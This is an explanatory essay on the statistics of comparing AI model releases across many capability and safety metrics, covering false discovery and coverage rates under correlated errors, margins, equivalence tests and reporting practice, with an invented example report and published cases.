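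When two comparisons share model B and both true leads are exactly at the margin, an analyst who tests each at 5% will wrongly declare that both exceed it about 1.2% of the time, compared with 0.25% if the errors were independent. If each model is tested on a separate draw of items, testing B on four times as many items as the others lowers the correlation between the estimated leads from 0.5 to 0.2. In a chain of releases, each compared with the one before, neighbouring differences have a correlation of −0.5.

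### Claims about a training method

A number called the seed controls random choices during training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so a different seed would produce a somewhat different model. If the claim is that a new model is better than the old one, this luck is part of what makes each model good or bad. But a claim that a new training method produces better models is about the average over many possible training runs. If the developer trained only one model with each method, the luck of those runs is an error that all the metrics share.

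For example, suppose the difference on each metric has a standard error of 0.8 points from its test items, and the choice of seeds shifts all the differences together with a standard deviation of 1 point. The errors then have a correlation of 1/(1 + 0.64) = 0.61, and the correct standard error is √1.64, or 1.28 points. If a method is exactly 2 points better, an analyst who uses 0.8 with a margin of 2 points will wrongly conclude that it exceeds the margin 15% of the time instead of 5%. Adding test items doesn't fix this, because only more training runs reduce the error from the seeds.

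### When positive correlation is safe

In 2001 Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) still keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) below q under a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset, or PRDS. The subset is the set of true null hypotheses. The condition is that

Pr((p₁, …, p_m) ∈ D | pᵢ = x) never falls as x rises,

for every metric i whose null hypothesis is true and every increasing set D. A set is increasing if raising any of the p-values in a list that belongs to it gives another list that belongs to it. Roughly, a higher p-value on a metric with no real effect must never make high p-values on the other metrics less likely.

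The condition is easier to check for one-sided normal tests. It holds if the error of each metric whose null hypothesis is true has a correlation of zero or more with the error of every other metric (Lei, 2026, *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*).

A report that tests only for worsening therefore has a stronger guarantee than one that tests in both directions. A margin doesn't change this, since testing whether a harm rate rose by more than δ is the same as subtracting δ from the estimated increase and testing whether the result is above zero. Evaluators first have to define each metric so that higher is worse, and this can turn a positive correlation into a negative one. For example, a judge that too readily labels answers as refusals lowers the measured rate of harmful answers and raises the measured rate of needless refusals. Higher is worse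 for both metrics, so their errors are negatively correlated and the guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee for intervals is narrower. In an early version of *Sign-Determining Confidence Intervals with FCR Control* (2014), Weinstein and Yekutieli note that positive dependence is enough to control the FCR if each interval has only a lower limit, such as "worse by at least 2.3 points". This result doesn't apply to intervals that can fall outside the band on either side.

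### Dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m

Benjamini and Yekutieli also showed that BH works under any dependence if it is run at q divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. *Sign-Determining Confidence Intervals with FCR Control* extends this correction to the FCR, and the correction also applies to early-exit intervals and tests against a margin. It can't be made smaller without further assumptions. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, points out that some forms of dependence reach the bound behind it.

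For 20 metrics the sum is about 3.6, so a q of 10% becomes 2.8%. In the earlier example with 20 metrics, a standard error of 0.8 points and a margin of 2, the procedure selected five differences, including two estimates of 3.6 points. With the correction, a list of five would require each estimate to reach 3.97 points. Only three differences remain: 8.0, −5.2 and 4.6.

Bonferroni's correction also works under any dependence, and it yields the same three differences. With R declarations, the harmonic correction tests each metric at level Rq/(3.6m), while Bonferroni tests it at q/m. The harmonic correction is more lenient only if the report declares at least four differences, or at least five when there are 40 metrics. With fewer declarations, Bonferroni gives narrower intervals and also limits the chance of making even one error.

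Another way to avoid assumptions about dependence is to replace p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so the chance of a value of 40 or more is then at most 1 in 40. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) proves that a version of BH for e-values controls the FDR under any dependence, with no correction. For m metrics and a target FDR of q, it rejects the null hypotheses for the r metrics with the largest e-values, where r is the largest number for which all r of those e-values are at least m/(qr).

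E-values don't make declarations easier when estimates are normally distributed. In the 20-metric example, making five declarations requires an e-value of at least 40 for each. Even with an e-value tuned in advance for that threshold, each estimate has to reach about 4.17 points, compared with 3.97 under the harmonic correction.

The main advantage of e-values is in reporting intervals. Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2022), in *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals*, construct intervals from e-values and report them at level 1 − Rq/m. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that this controls the FCR under any dependence and any selection rule, even one that uses the adjusted intervals. A developer could therefore choose which results to announce by any method, as long as they set the level of the intervals according to the number announced.

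### A counterexample for two-sided tests

Ordinary BH on two-sided tests against zero lies between these results. The p-values need not satisfy PRDS, because a two-sided test treats high and low estimates alike. But in simulations with normal errors, the FDR stayed below q whatever the correlation, and for about twenty years most statisticians believed it always would. Benjamini called the evidence "simutheoretical" because it combined simulations with partial proofs.

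Dobriban's *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (July 2026) showed that the conjecture is false. Dobriban gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro only the mathematical definition of BH and asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture. After about 90 minutes, the model produced a counterexample and a proof, which he checked.

The counterexample has three blocks of tests and one shared source of error, Z, which follows a standard normal distribution. Each estimate also has an independent error that brings its total variance to 1.

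| Share of tests | True value (standard errors) | Contribution of the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0 | +0.30 Z |
| 1% | 2.4 | −0.30 Z |
| 3% | 4.4 | −0.72 Z |

At a nominal level of 1%, the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04% once the number of tests is large enough. In Dobriban's simulations, it was about 1.036% with 20,000 tests. With 5,000 or 10,000 tests, any excess over 1% was too small to detect.

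Sun traces the excess to rare, high values of Z. If Z is 3, the estimates in the first block shift from 0 to 0.9 on average, while the real effects shrink from 2.4 to 1.5 and from 4.4 to about 2.2. This makes false discoveries more common and true ones harder to make. Z exceeds 1.5 only about 6% of the time, but those cases contribute 0.24 percentage points to the FDR in Sun's simulation, four times their proportional share.

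### How large can the excess be?

Lei constructed worse examples for every level q. With enough tests and an unfavourable correlation, BH's FDR can get arbitrarily close to the values in the table. These values are lower bounds on the worst-case FDR, which may be higher.

| Nominal level q | Two-sided tests against zero | One-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 15.2% |
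| 20% | 23.1% | 28.0% |

As q approaches zero, the ratio of the FDR to q grows without limit, but only in proportion to √log(1/q). All the correlations in the two-sided examples are positive, so positive correlation does not guarantee FDR control for two-sided tests. The one-sided examples need negative correlations between the true nulls and the real effects, because otherwise PRDS would hold and guarantee FDR control.

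Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved an upper limit for any number of tests and any correlations between normal errors:

FDR ≤ u(1 + log(1/u)), where u = Cπ₀q.

Here π₀ is the share of true nulls, and C is e (about 2.72) for two-sided tests and 2e for one-sided tests. The formula applies when u is below 1. With q at 5% and every null true, the limit for two-sided tests is 41%. For 40 metrics, the harmonic sum gives a lower limit of 21%, and Wei's limit is lower only above about 1,900 tests. Wei also proved that, for models with a fixed number of shared error sources, Lei's examples have the worst possible growth rate as q falls.

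The FDR in realistic reports is probably much nearer 5% than 21%. In one of Wei's examples, 199 tests have no real effect and one has a strong effect, and the error in that one test has a correlation of −0.3 with the error in each of the others. At q = 5%, the FDR is slightly below 5% for both one-sided and two-sided tests. It exceeds q only when q is much smaller, and at q = 0.5% the excess is about 1% of q.

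Two other results cover special cases. Zhang (2026), in *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests*, proves that when no effect in a report is real, BH keeps its nominal level under any correlation if q is small enough for the number of tests. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure*, prove a limit on the FDR for tests whose correlation fades with distance in an ordered list. That condition suits positions along a genome better than benchmarks, which have no natural order.

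### From point nulls to a null band

Dobriban's counterexample, Zhang's result and Lei's two-sided examples all concern point nulls, where an error means declaring a difference when the true difference is exactly zero. The failure carries over to nulls that are a band around zero, because a test with a tiny margin is almost the same as a test against zero and fails on the same examples.

If the margin is several standard errors wide, the test behaves like a one-sided test at the nearer edge, and Lei's one-sided examples apply. Those examples require negative correlations, but positive correlation can have the same effect when a report covers both gains and losses. For example, if the immaterial differences are small gains and the material ones are losses, a judge that happens to favour the new model pushes the small gains above +δ and the losses back towards −δ. With enough metrics and q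 at 5%, the FDR could exceed 8%, but only if nearly all the immaterial differences lie at the edge of the band, because those well inside it rarely produce a false declaration.

Wei's upper limit also applies here, with C = 2e. His proof for one-sided tests requires only that the estimate exceed the margin by no more than its own error, which holds whenever the true difference lies inside the band. But when q is 5%, this limit is 63%, so the harmonic limit of 21% for 40 metrics is again more useful.

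The FCR is at least as high as the FDR, because every wrong claim comes with an interval that misses the true difference. Weinstein and Yekutieli used simulations to study dependence, which their theorem doesn't cover. They imitated the brain-imaging study with a cube of 1,000 points and 16 people, adding smooth noise so that neighbouring points had positively correlated errors. With q at 10%, the estimated FCR was below 10% in almost every setting, across three degrees of smoothness and several strengths and proportions of real effects.

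This is encouraging for positively correlated metrics, but each setting had only 100 simulated datasets, and the band had zero width. The simulations also placed real effects at random, whereas in evaluation reports, real effects and shared errors may affect the same benchmarks. Coding benchmarks, for example, may improve together and share the software that runs the agent. Sun likewise warns that simulations with randomly placed effects cannot reveal the alignment that makes Dobriban's example fail.

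### A 5% average can hide a report that is mostly wrong

Correlation makes the number of false declarations vary more from report to report, even when the average error rate stays at or below q. In an extreme case, 40 metrics all have true differences at the upper edge of a wide band. If their errors are independent, BH at 5% makes at least one false declaration in about 5% of reports, usually just one. If their errors are identical, all 40 p-values are equal. The FDR is still 5%, but now 5% of reports wrongly declare all 40 differences and the rest declare none.

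In a less extreme report, four of the 40 metrics have true differences of 5 points and 36 have true differences of 2 points, exactly at the margin. The standard error is 0.8 points, and half of each error's variance comes from one shared source. When the shared error is near zero, BH at 5% detects nearly all of the four 5-point differences and almost never declares any of the other 36. When the shared error is two standard deviations above zero, BH also declares about three of the 36, and roughly 40% of its declarations are wrong. These false declarations all favor the new model, so they would look like consistent evidence that it is better.

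Sun measured this variation in 1,000 datasets of 10,000 genes, combining noise from real liver samples with simulated effects. With q at 10% and 90% of the genes unaffected, an average of 8.0% of the discoveries were false, which is below the 9% that BH guarantees for independent tests. But the standard deviation across datasets was 12.8 percentage points. An average of 27% of discoveries were false in the worst fifth of the datasets and 1.5% in the best fifth.

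The average is more stable because a shared error that makes all the estimates more extreme usually increases both false and true discoveries, so their ratio changes less than either count does. Sun calculates that for weak correlations, typically around 0.1, the average moves by about 1% of its nominal value, while the standard deviation is about 60% of that value.

He also estimates the share of false discoveries in a particular dataset from the overall spread of its results. Across the 1,000 datasets, this estimate had a correlation of 0.96 with the true share. For a leukaemia study of 7,128 genes, where BH at 10% gives 1,579 discoveries, the estimated false share is 54%. The method needs thousands of tests to estimate the shape of the noise, so it would not work for a report with 40 metrics.

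### Resampling all the metrics together

When several metrics come from the same items, evaluators can estimate the correlation between their errors by resampling whole items. One version flips signs at random:

1. For each item, calculate the new model's score minus the old model's on every metric.
2. Subtract each metric's average difference, which leaves the residuals.
3. Toss a coin for each item, and on tails reverse the signs of all its residuals together.
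4. Average the residuals for each metric, divide by its standard error, and record the largest result, ignoring signs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times, and find the value c that the largest result exceeds 5% of the time.

Reversing the signs of all of an item's residuals together preserves the correlation between metrics. If items come in clusters, evaluators toss one coin per cluster to decide whether to reverse the residuals of every item in it. Each metric's interval extends c standard errors on either side of its estimate. With enough items, all the intervals contain their true differences at once about 95% of the time, so readers can choose any interval and compare it with any margin.

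Bonferroni's intervals already have this property, so the benefit of resampling is narrower intervals. With 40 metrics, a standard error of 0.8 points and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, Bonferroni's intervals extend 2.6 points on either side of the estimate. Joint resampling reduces this only slightly, to about 2.5 points. At a correlation of 0.9, it reduces it to about 2.1.

The simple version is unreliable with few items. *Confidence Regions for a Mean from Sign-Flipped Residuals* (Zinovev, 2026) calculates that, for a single metric with normal errors, its nominal 5% error rate is actually 10.4% with ten observations and 6.6% with 30. The paper proposes a threshold that is about 15% larger with 30 observations and 4% larger with 500. This threshold is valid for any sample size and any correlation between metrics, provided that each observation's error is equally likely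 to be positive or negative. Rare failures violate this condition, because a model that fails once in 1,000 tests has many tiny errors in one direction and one large error in the other.

Resampling items also cannot reveal an error common to all of them. If one judge grades every answer, each resample contains that judge's bias. Resampling also cannot show how much a result depends on the luck of a single training run. To include the training seed, evaluators would have to train several models with each method and flip signs by training run instead of by item. Testing at 5% requires at least six pairs of runs. Five pairs allow only 32 patterns of signs, and every pattern has an opposite that gives the same result, so the smallest possible error rate is 2/32, or 6.25%.

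## What would such a report look like?

This section uses an invented example in which a developer compares a new model with its predecessor on ten metrics, six for capability and four for safety. All scores are percentages, and higher is better. The metrics share no test items, runs or grader, so their errors are independent. To keep the arithmetic short, every difference has a standard error of 1 point and a margin of 2 points. A real report would probably need a smaller margin for unauthorised actions. The developer holds the false coverage rate (FCR) to 10%.

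### Ten metrics, five material differences

The table sorts the metrics by the size of the difference. The cutoff is the largest p-value that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) accepts at that rank.

| Metric | New minus old (points) | p against the band | BH cutoff | Printed interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks solved | +6.1 | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 4.5 to 8.1 | Material gain |
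| Prompt injections resisted | −5.2 | 0.0007 | 0.02 | −7.2 to −3.6 | Material worsening |
| Maths problems solved | +4.6 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 3.0 to 6.6 | Material gain |
| Questions on long documents | +4.3 | 0.011 | 0.04 | 2.7 to 6.3 | Material gain |
| Harmful requests refused | +3.9 | 0.029 | 0.05 | 2.3 to 5.9 | Material gain |
| Computer-use tasks completed | +3.1 | 0.136 | 0.06 | none | Undetermined |
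| Science questions | +2.4 | 0.34 | 0.07 | none | Undetermined |
| Agent tasks without an unauthorised action | −1.7 | 0.62 | 0.08 | none | Undetermined |
| Permitted requests answered | +0.8 | 0.89 | 0.09 | none | Undetermined |
| Medical questions | +0.3 | 0.97 | 0.10 | none | Negligible (by a separate test) |

The fifth p-value is the last to meet its cutoff, so the developer declares five material differences. Each printed interval is an early-exit interval at level 1 − 5 × 0.10/10 = 95%.

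Other rules give between three and seven declarations from the same ten estimates. The two middle columns show how large the fifth and sixth estimates would have to be.

| Rule | Threshold for the 3.9 | Threshold for the 3.1 | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BH on tests against zero | 1.96 | 1.88 | 7 |
| BH on tests against the band, or adjusted early-exit intervals | 3.64 | 3.55 | 5 |
| Adjusted symmetric intervals outside the band | 3.96 | 3.88 | 4 |
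| BH against the band with the harmonic correction | 4.12 | 4.04 | 4 |
| Bonferroni against the band | 4.33 | 4.33 | 3 |

Whether the 3.9-point gain in refusals counts as material depends on the method. The symmetric 95% interval starts at 1.94, just below the 2-point threshold, while the early-exit interval starts at 2.26, above it. The gain also does not qualify as material under the harmonic correction or Bonferroni, so a reader who doubts that the errors are independent should treat it as unproven.

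The 3.1-point gain in computer use would pass only the tests against zero. It would fail the test against 2 points even if computer use were the only metric in the report, because its estimate would have to reach 3.28 points at the 10% level. A model with a true lead of exactly 2 points would produce an estimate of 3.1 or more about one time in seven. With twice as many test items, an estimate of 3.1 would just pass, although new items would also change the estimate.

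### Sentences for each verdict

Krishnamachari contrasts two ways of reporting that a scheduling method reduces delays. The weak version claims only a 60% improvement, which could come from a real gain, one lucky run or an unrealistic workload. The strong version gives the number of runs, the range of conditions tested and when the advantage shrinks. Readers of a model comparison need the estimate, its interval, the margin and the number of metrics the developer chose from.

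A declared gain could read:

> The new model's solve rate on coding tasks was 6.1 points higher than the old one's (adjusted 95% interval 4.5 to 8.1). The whole interval is above the 2-point margin we set before testing. This is one of five material differences we selected from ten metrics, using a method that limits the false coverage rate to 10%.

A declared worsening should be just as direct:

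> The new model resisted 5.2 points fewer prompt injections (adjusted 95% interval 3.6 to 7.2 fewer). This is a material worsening.

A negligible difference needs a test of its own:

> The models' scores on medical questions differed by 0.3 points (90% interval −1.3 to 1.9). Before testing, we chose this metric for an equivalence test at the 5% level. The result (p = 0.045) supports a true difference of less than 2 points in either direction.

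For an undetermined difference, the sentence should include a bad outcome that the data still allow:

> The new model's rate of completing agent tasks without an unauthorised action was 1.7 points lower (standard error 1.0). We cannot tell whether the new model is materially worse, because the data are consistent with both a true decline of 3 points and no change.

The computer-use gain needs similar wording. The developer can report the estimate of 3.1 points and say that the true gain may or may not exceed 2. Calling the gain "statistically significant" would add the claim that it differs from zero, so the developer would also have to plan and correct the tests against zero.

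### "No material difference" does not mean "safe"

Suppose the new model's true score for avoiding unauthorised actions is 3 points lower, a decline of 1.5 times the margin. If the five declared differences stay as they are, the estimated decline has to reach 3.55 points before the developer declares a worsening. That happens only 29% of the time, so a report with no declared worsening on this metric is weak evidence of safety.

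Developers already draw this kind of conclusion from tests against zero. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls the model "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" to its predecessor on all types of disallowed content except gore and sexual content. Yet the share of acceptable responses fell from 90.4% to 82.7% for hateful content and from 100% to 94.3% for extremism. (OpenAI chose difficult prompts, so these are not failure rates in ordinary use.)

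The models' extremism scores are consistent with a test of only 53 conversations, since 52/53 is 98.1% and 50/53 is 94.3%. If the test had 53 conversations, the new model failed three times and the old one never did, which gives p = 0.25 in the exact paired test that OpenAI used. The difference could have been significant only if the new model had failed at least six times, a drop of 11 points. With three failures in 53, the new model's true failure rate on such prompts could be as high as 14%.

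The card for GPT-5.5 itself has similar wording. OpenAI described the model as "on par" with GPT-5.4 Thinking and said most regressions were not statistically significant, while the extremism score fell from 100% to 92.5%.

In the Instant card, OpenAI also inferred from overlapping confidence intervals that models did not differ in gender stereotyping. Overlap is a poor test even of whether a difference is zero. If two scores have independent errors and equal standard errors, their 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at the 5% level when they are 2.8 apart.

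A test that finds no harm can also be weak evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a result should shift a reader's beliefs. With 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful requests, a model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts passes 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate passes 77% of the time. After a pass, a reader who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. If the two rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would lower it to about 7%. Kaur compared eight test suites with this standard and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

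A developer has to test directly the claim that a model is not materially worse. A non-inferiority test does this, with a decline of 2 points or more as its null hypothesis. At the 5% level, the estimate must be above −2 + 1.645, or about −0.36 points. In the invented report, the new model passes on harmful requests (+3.9) and permitted requests (+0.8), but fails on prompt injections (−5.2) and unauthorised actions (−1.7). An equivalence test also rules out a large gain, so it suits a claim that two models are interchangeable.

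These tests need their own error limit, because BH limits wrong claims of a material difference but not of a negligible one. If a release requires the model to pass all four safety tests, each test can use the full 5% error rate. If the report instead lists every passed test as a separate finding, the developer has to correct for four claims. With Bonferroni, each estimate must be above +0.24 points.

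Some researchers already make this correction. *PRISM* divides a 5% error rate among five equivalence claims and uses 98% intervals. *NOLLI* reports equivalence between English and Korean puzzles for 12 models after a Holm correction, a stepwise and slightly less strict version of Bonferroni.

The medical result shows why the developer must choose the metrics for these tests in advance. Its p-value of 0.045 passes a single planned test at the 5% level. If the developer had searched all ten metrics for the smallest difference, the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.005, and the claim would fail. Adding the 10% error budget for material differences to the 5% budget for the equivalence claim, the expected share of wrong claims among both kinds together is at most 15%.

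### Separate families for capability and safety

A family is the set of metrics that an analyst corrects together. Putting all ten metrics in one family lets capability results change the standard for safety claims.

Suppose the developer uses symmetric intervals, so the 3.9-point gain in refusals falls just short of the 3.96-point threshold. The developer then adds two easy benchmarks on which the new model is certain to win. With 12 metrics and seven declarations, each interval needs a confidence level of only 94.2%, and the threshold falls to 3.89 points. The gain in refusals now counts as material, although the model's safety hasn't changed. The threshold for early-exit intervals would also fall, from 3.64 to 3.57 points, but it cannot fall below 3.28 however many easy metrics the developer adds, so the 3.1-point gain would remain undeclared.

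Adding metrics can also hide a decline. If the refusal score had fallen by 3.9 points, the drop would count as material under early-exit intervals, but adding eight benchmarks on which the models barely differ would remove it from the list.

Running the procedure separately on the six capability metrics and the four safety metrics prevents added coding benchmarks from affecting the safety findings. With a limit of 10% for each family, the developer still declares the same five differences, and all the intervals keep their 95% level. But the expected share of wrong declarations in the whole report can reach 19% instead of 10%, which would happen if every true difference lay exactly on the edge of the band. A limit of 5% for each family brings the limit for the whole report back to 10%, but the developer can then no longer declare the gain in refusals, because its p-value of 0.029 is above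 the new cutoff of 0.025. If different people act on the capability and safety findings, 10% for each family seems reasonable.

The right family of tests to correct for also depends on the decision. Schultzberg's exemption for guardrail metrics applies only to the decision to launch. When experimenters decide whether to abort, a false alarm on any metric can cause the wrong decision, so the correction has to include every metric. The same applies to a developer that would halt a release if any safety metric was declared worse.

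### What to fix before testing

The developer should record these choices before scoring the new model:

- **The metrics and their families.** Krishnamachari recommends choosing one primary metric and a few secondary ones, and reporting the secondary ones even if they are unflattering.
- **Subscores.** Suppose the developer replaced the coding score with scores for five programming languages, each based on a fifth of the tasks and each up by 6.1 points. The number of declarations would rise from five to nine, and the level of every interval would fall from 95% to 93.6%, although the underlying tasks are the same. The simplest rule is to include only the total in the family and describe the subscores without making claims about them.
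- **The direction and the margins.** The plan should state which direction is worse on each metric, give the margin for each direction and explain where it comes from.
- **The error rates.** These include q for each family, and the level and list of metrics for any equivalence or non-inferiority tests.
- **The amount of testing.** Adding items until a result passes invalidates the error rate. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, researchers who checked their data 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05 got a false positive in 37.6% of studies.
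- **The set-up.** The judge, prompts, tools, number of runs and rules for excluding failed runs can all change a score.

Plans sometimes have to change. Zhang and Yang, who compared old and new versions of AI judges, fixed their plan in six stages and logged 17 amendments, each before they saw the results it affected. A log like this lets readers check whether a change could have favoured one outcome.

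### What to publish

The developer should publish the estimate and standard error for every metric, including those with no declared difference. Readers can then apply their own margins and see how many metrics were tested to find the declared differences. The developer should also publish the number of items and runs, any changes to the plan, and the correlations between metrics' errors.

When a report doesn't declare that a difference exceeds the size that matters, it helps to say how large a difference the data exclude. For example, Zhang and Yang tested whether giving two judges the same facts would bring their grades closer. They found no clear effect and reported that an equivalence test excluded any effect of 0.143 standard deviations or more.

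Item-by-item results are more useful than summary statistics because readers can use them to calculate paired standard errors and correlations. If the questions must stay private, the developer can publish whether each model passed each numbered item without revealing the text.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* shows how much the totals can hide. Two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems. But 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong, and 8.5% changed from wrong to right. With that much disagreement, evaluators would need about 3,800 problems for an 80% chance of showing that two equally accurate versions differ by less than 2 points. (The paper's own figure of 2,730 is too low for the same reason as its other sample sizes.)

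The same paper proposes a five-line reporting standard: declare a margin, run the paired test, report how many answers changed, state the sample size needed, and release item-level results. It also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None stated a numerical margin in advance or came with item-level results for the tasks in question.

### The nearest published examples

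No published AI evaluation appears to use the full procedure, but several use parts of it. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) tests whether a difference exceeds a chosen size instead of zero. It compares two ways for a language model to answer questions about research papers: retrieving relevant passages, or consulting a wiki that a model compiled beforehand. Before testing, the researchers decided to require a 95% probability that the true advantage was at least 2 points.

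The average advantage on mapping connections between papers was 6.6 points, with a 97% probability of being at least 2 points, so it passed. The advantage on the structure of the answers was 1.6 points, with an interval from 0.75 to 2.88. That would pass a test against zero, but the probability that the advantage was at least 2 points was only 28%.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) also sets a minimum difference in advance, for comparing how severe models' worst outputs are. To declare a difference, it requires, among other conditions, that the two models' intervals do not overlap and that the estimated difference exceeds the minimum. But these two conditions do not show that the true difference exceeds the minimum.

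*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) fixed a 2-point margin in advance and defined non-inferiority and equivalence separately. It advises a smaller margin when a wrong action costs much more than a human review. Its analysis scripts accept any margin, so readers can easily repeat the tests with their own.

The closest match for safety metrics is *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which compares six models with and without three kinds of scaffold, using 60,112 scored responses from four safety benchmarks. Its public plan set a margin of 2 points before data collection, and the paper lists nine places where the final study differed, or may have differed, from the plan.

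Its results include three of the four verdicts. ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 points. The drop was statistically significant after a Holm correction, but its 90% interval, from −1.2 to −0.3, lies well inside the band, so the paper calls the effect negligible. Map-reduce, which splits a question into parts for separate workers, lowered the score by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −8.1 to −6.4. The paper tests this drop only against zero, but the estimate is about 12 standard errors beyond the 2-point margin, so the drop would count as material even after a Bonferroni correction.

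The third verdict, undetermined, appears in the results for individual benchmarks, where only four of the 12 comparisons passed the equivalence test. Opposite effects on individual benchmarks also offset each other in the combined score. A scaffold in which a second agent criticises the first lowered the combined score by only 0.8 points, but raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1.

To follow the full procedure, the study would also have had to test every difference against the margin, correct for all the metrics it selected from and adjust the intervals it highlighted. These steps would still not have explained the 7.3-point drop. The map-reduce software usually removed the multiple-choice options before passing questions to the workers, so the changed format, rather than less safe behaviour, may account for much of the drop.
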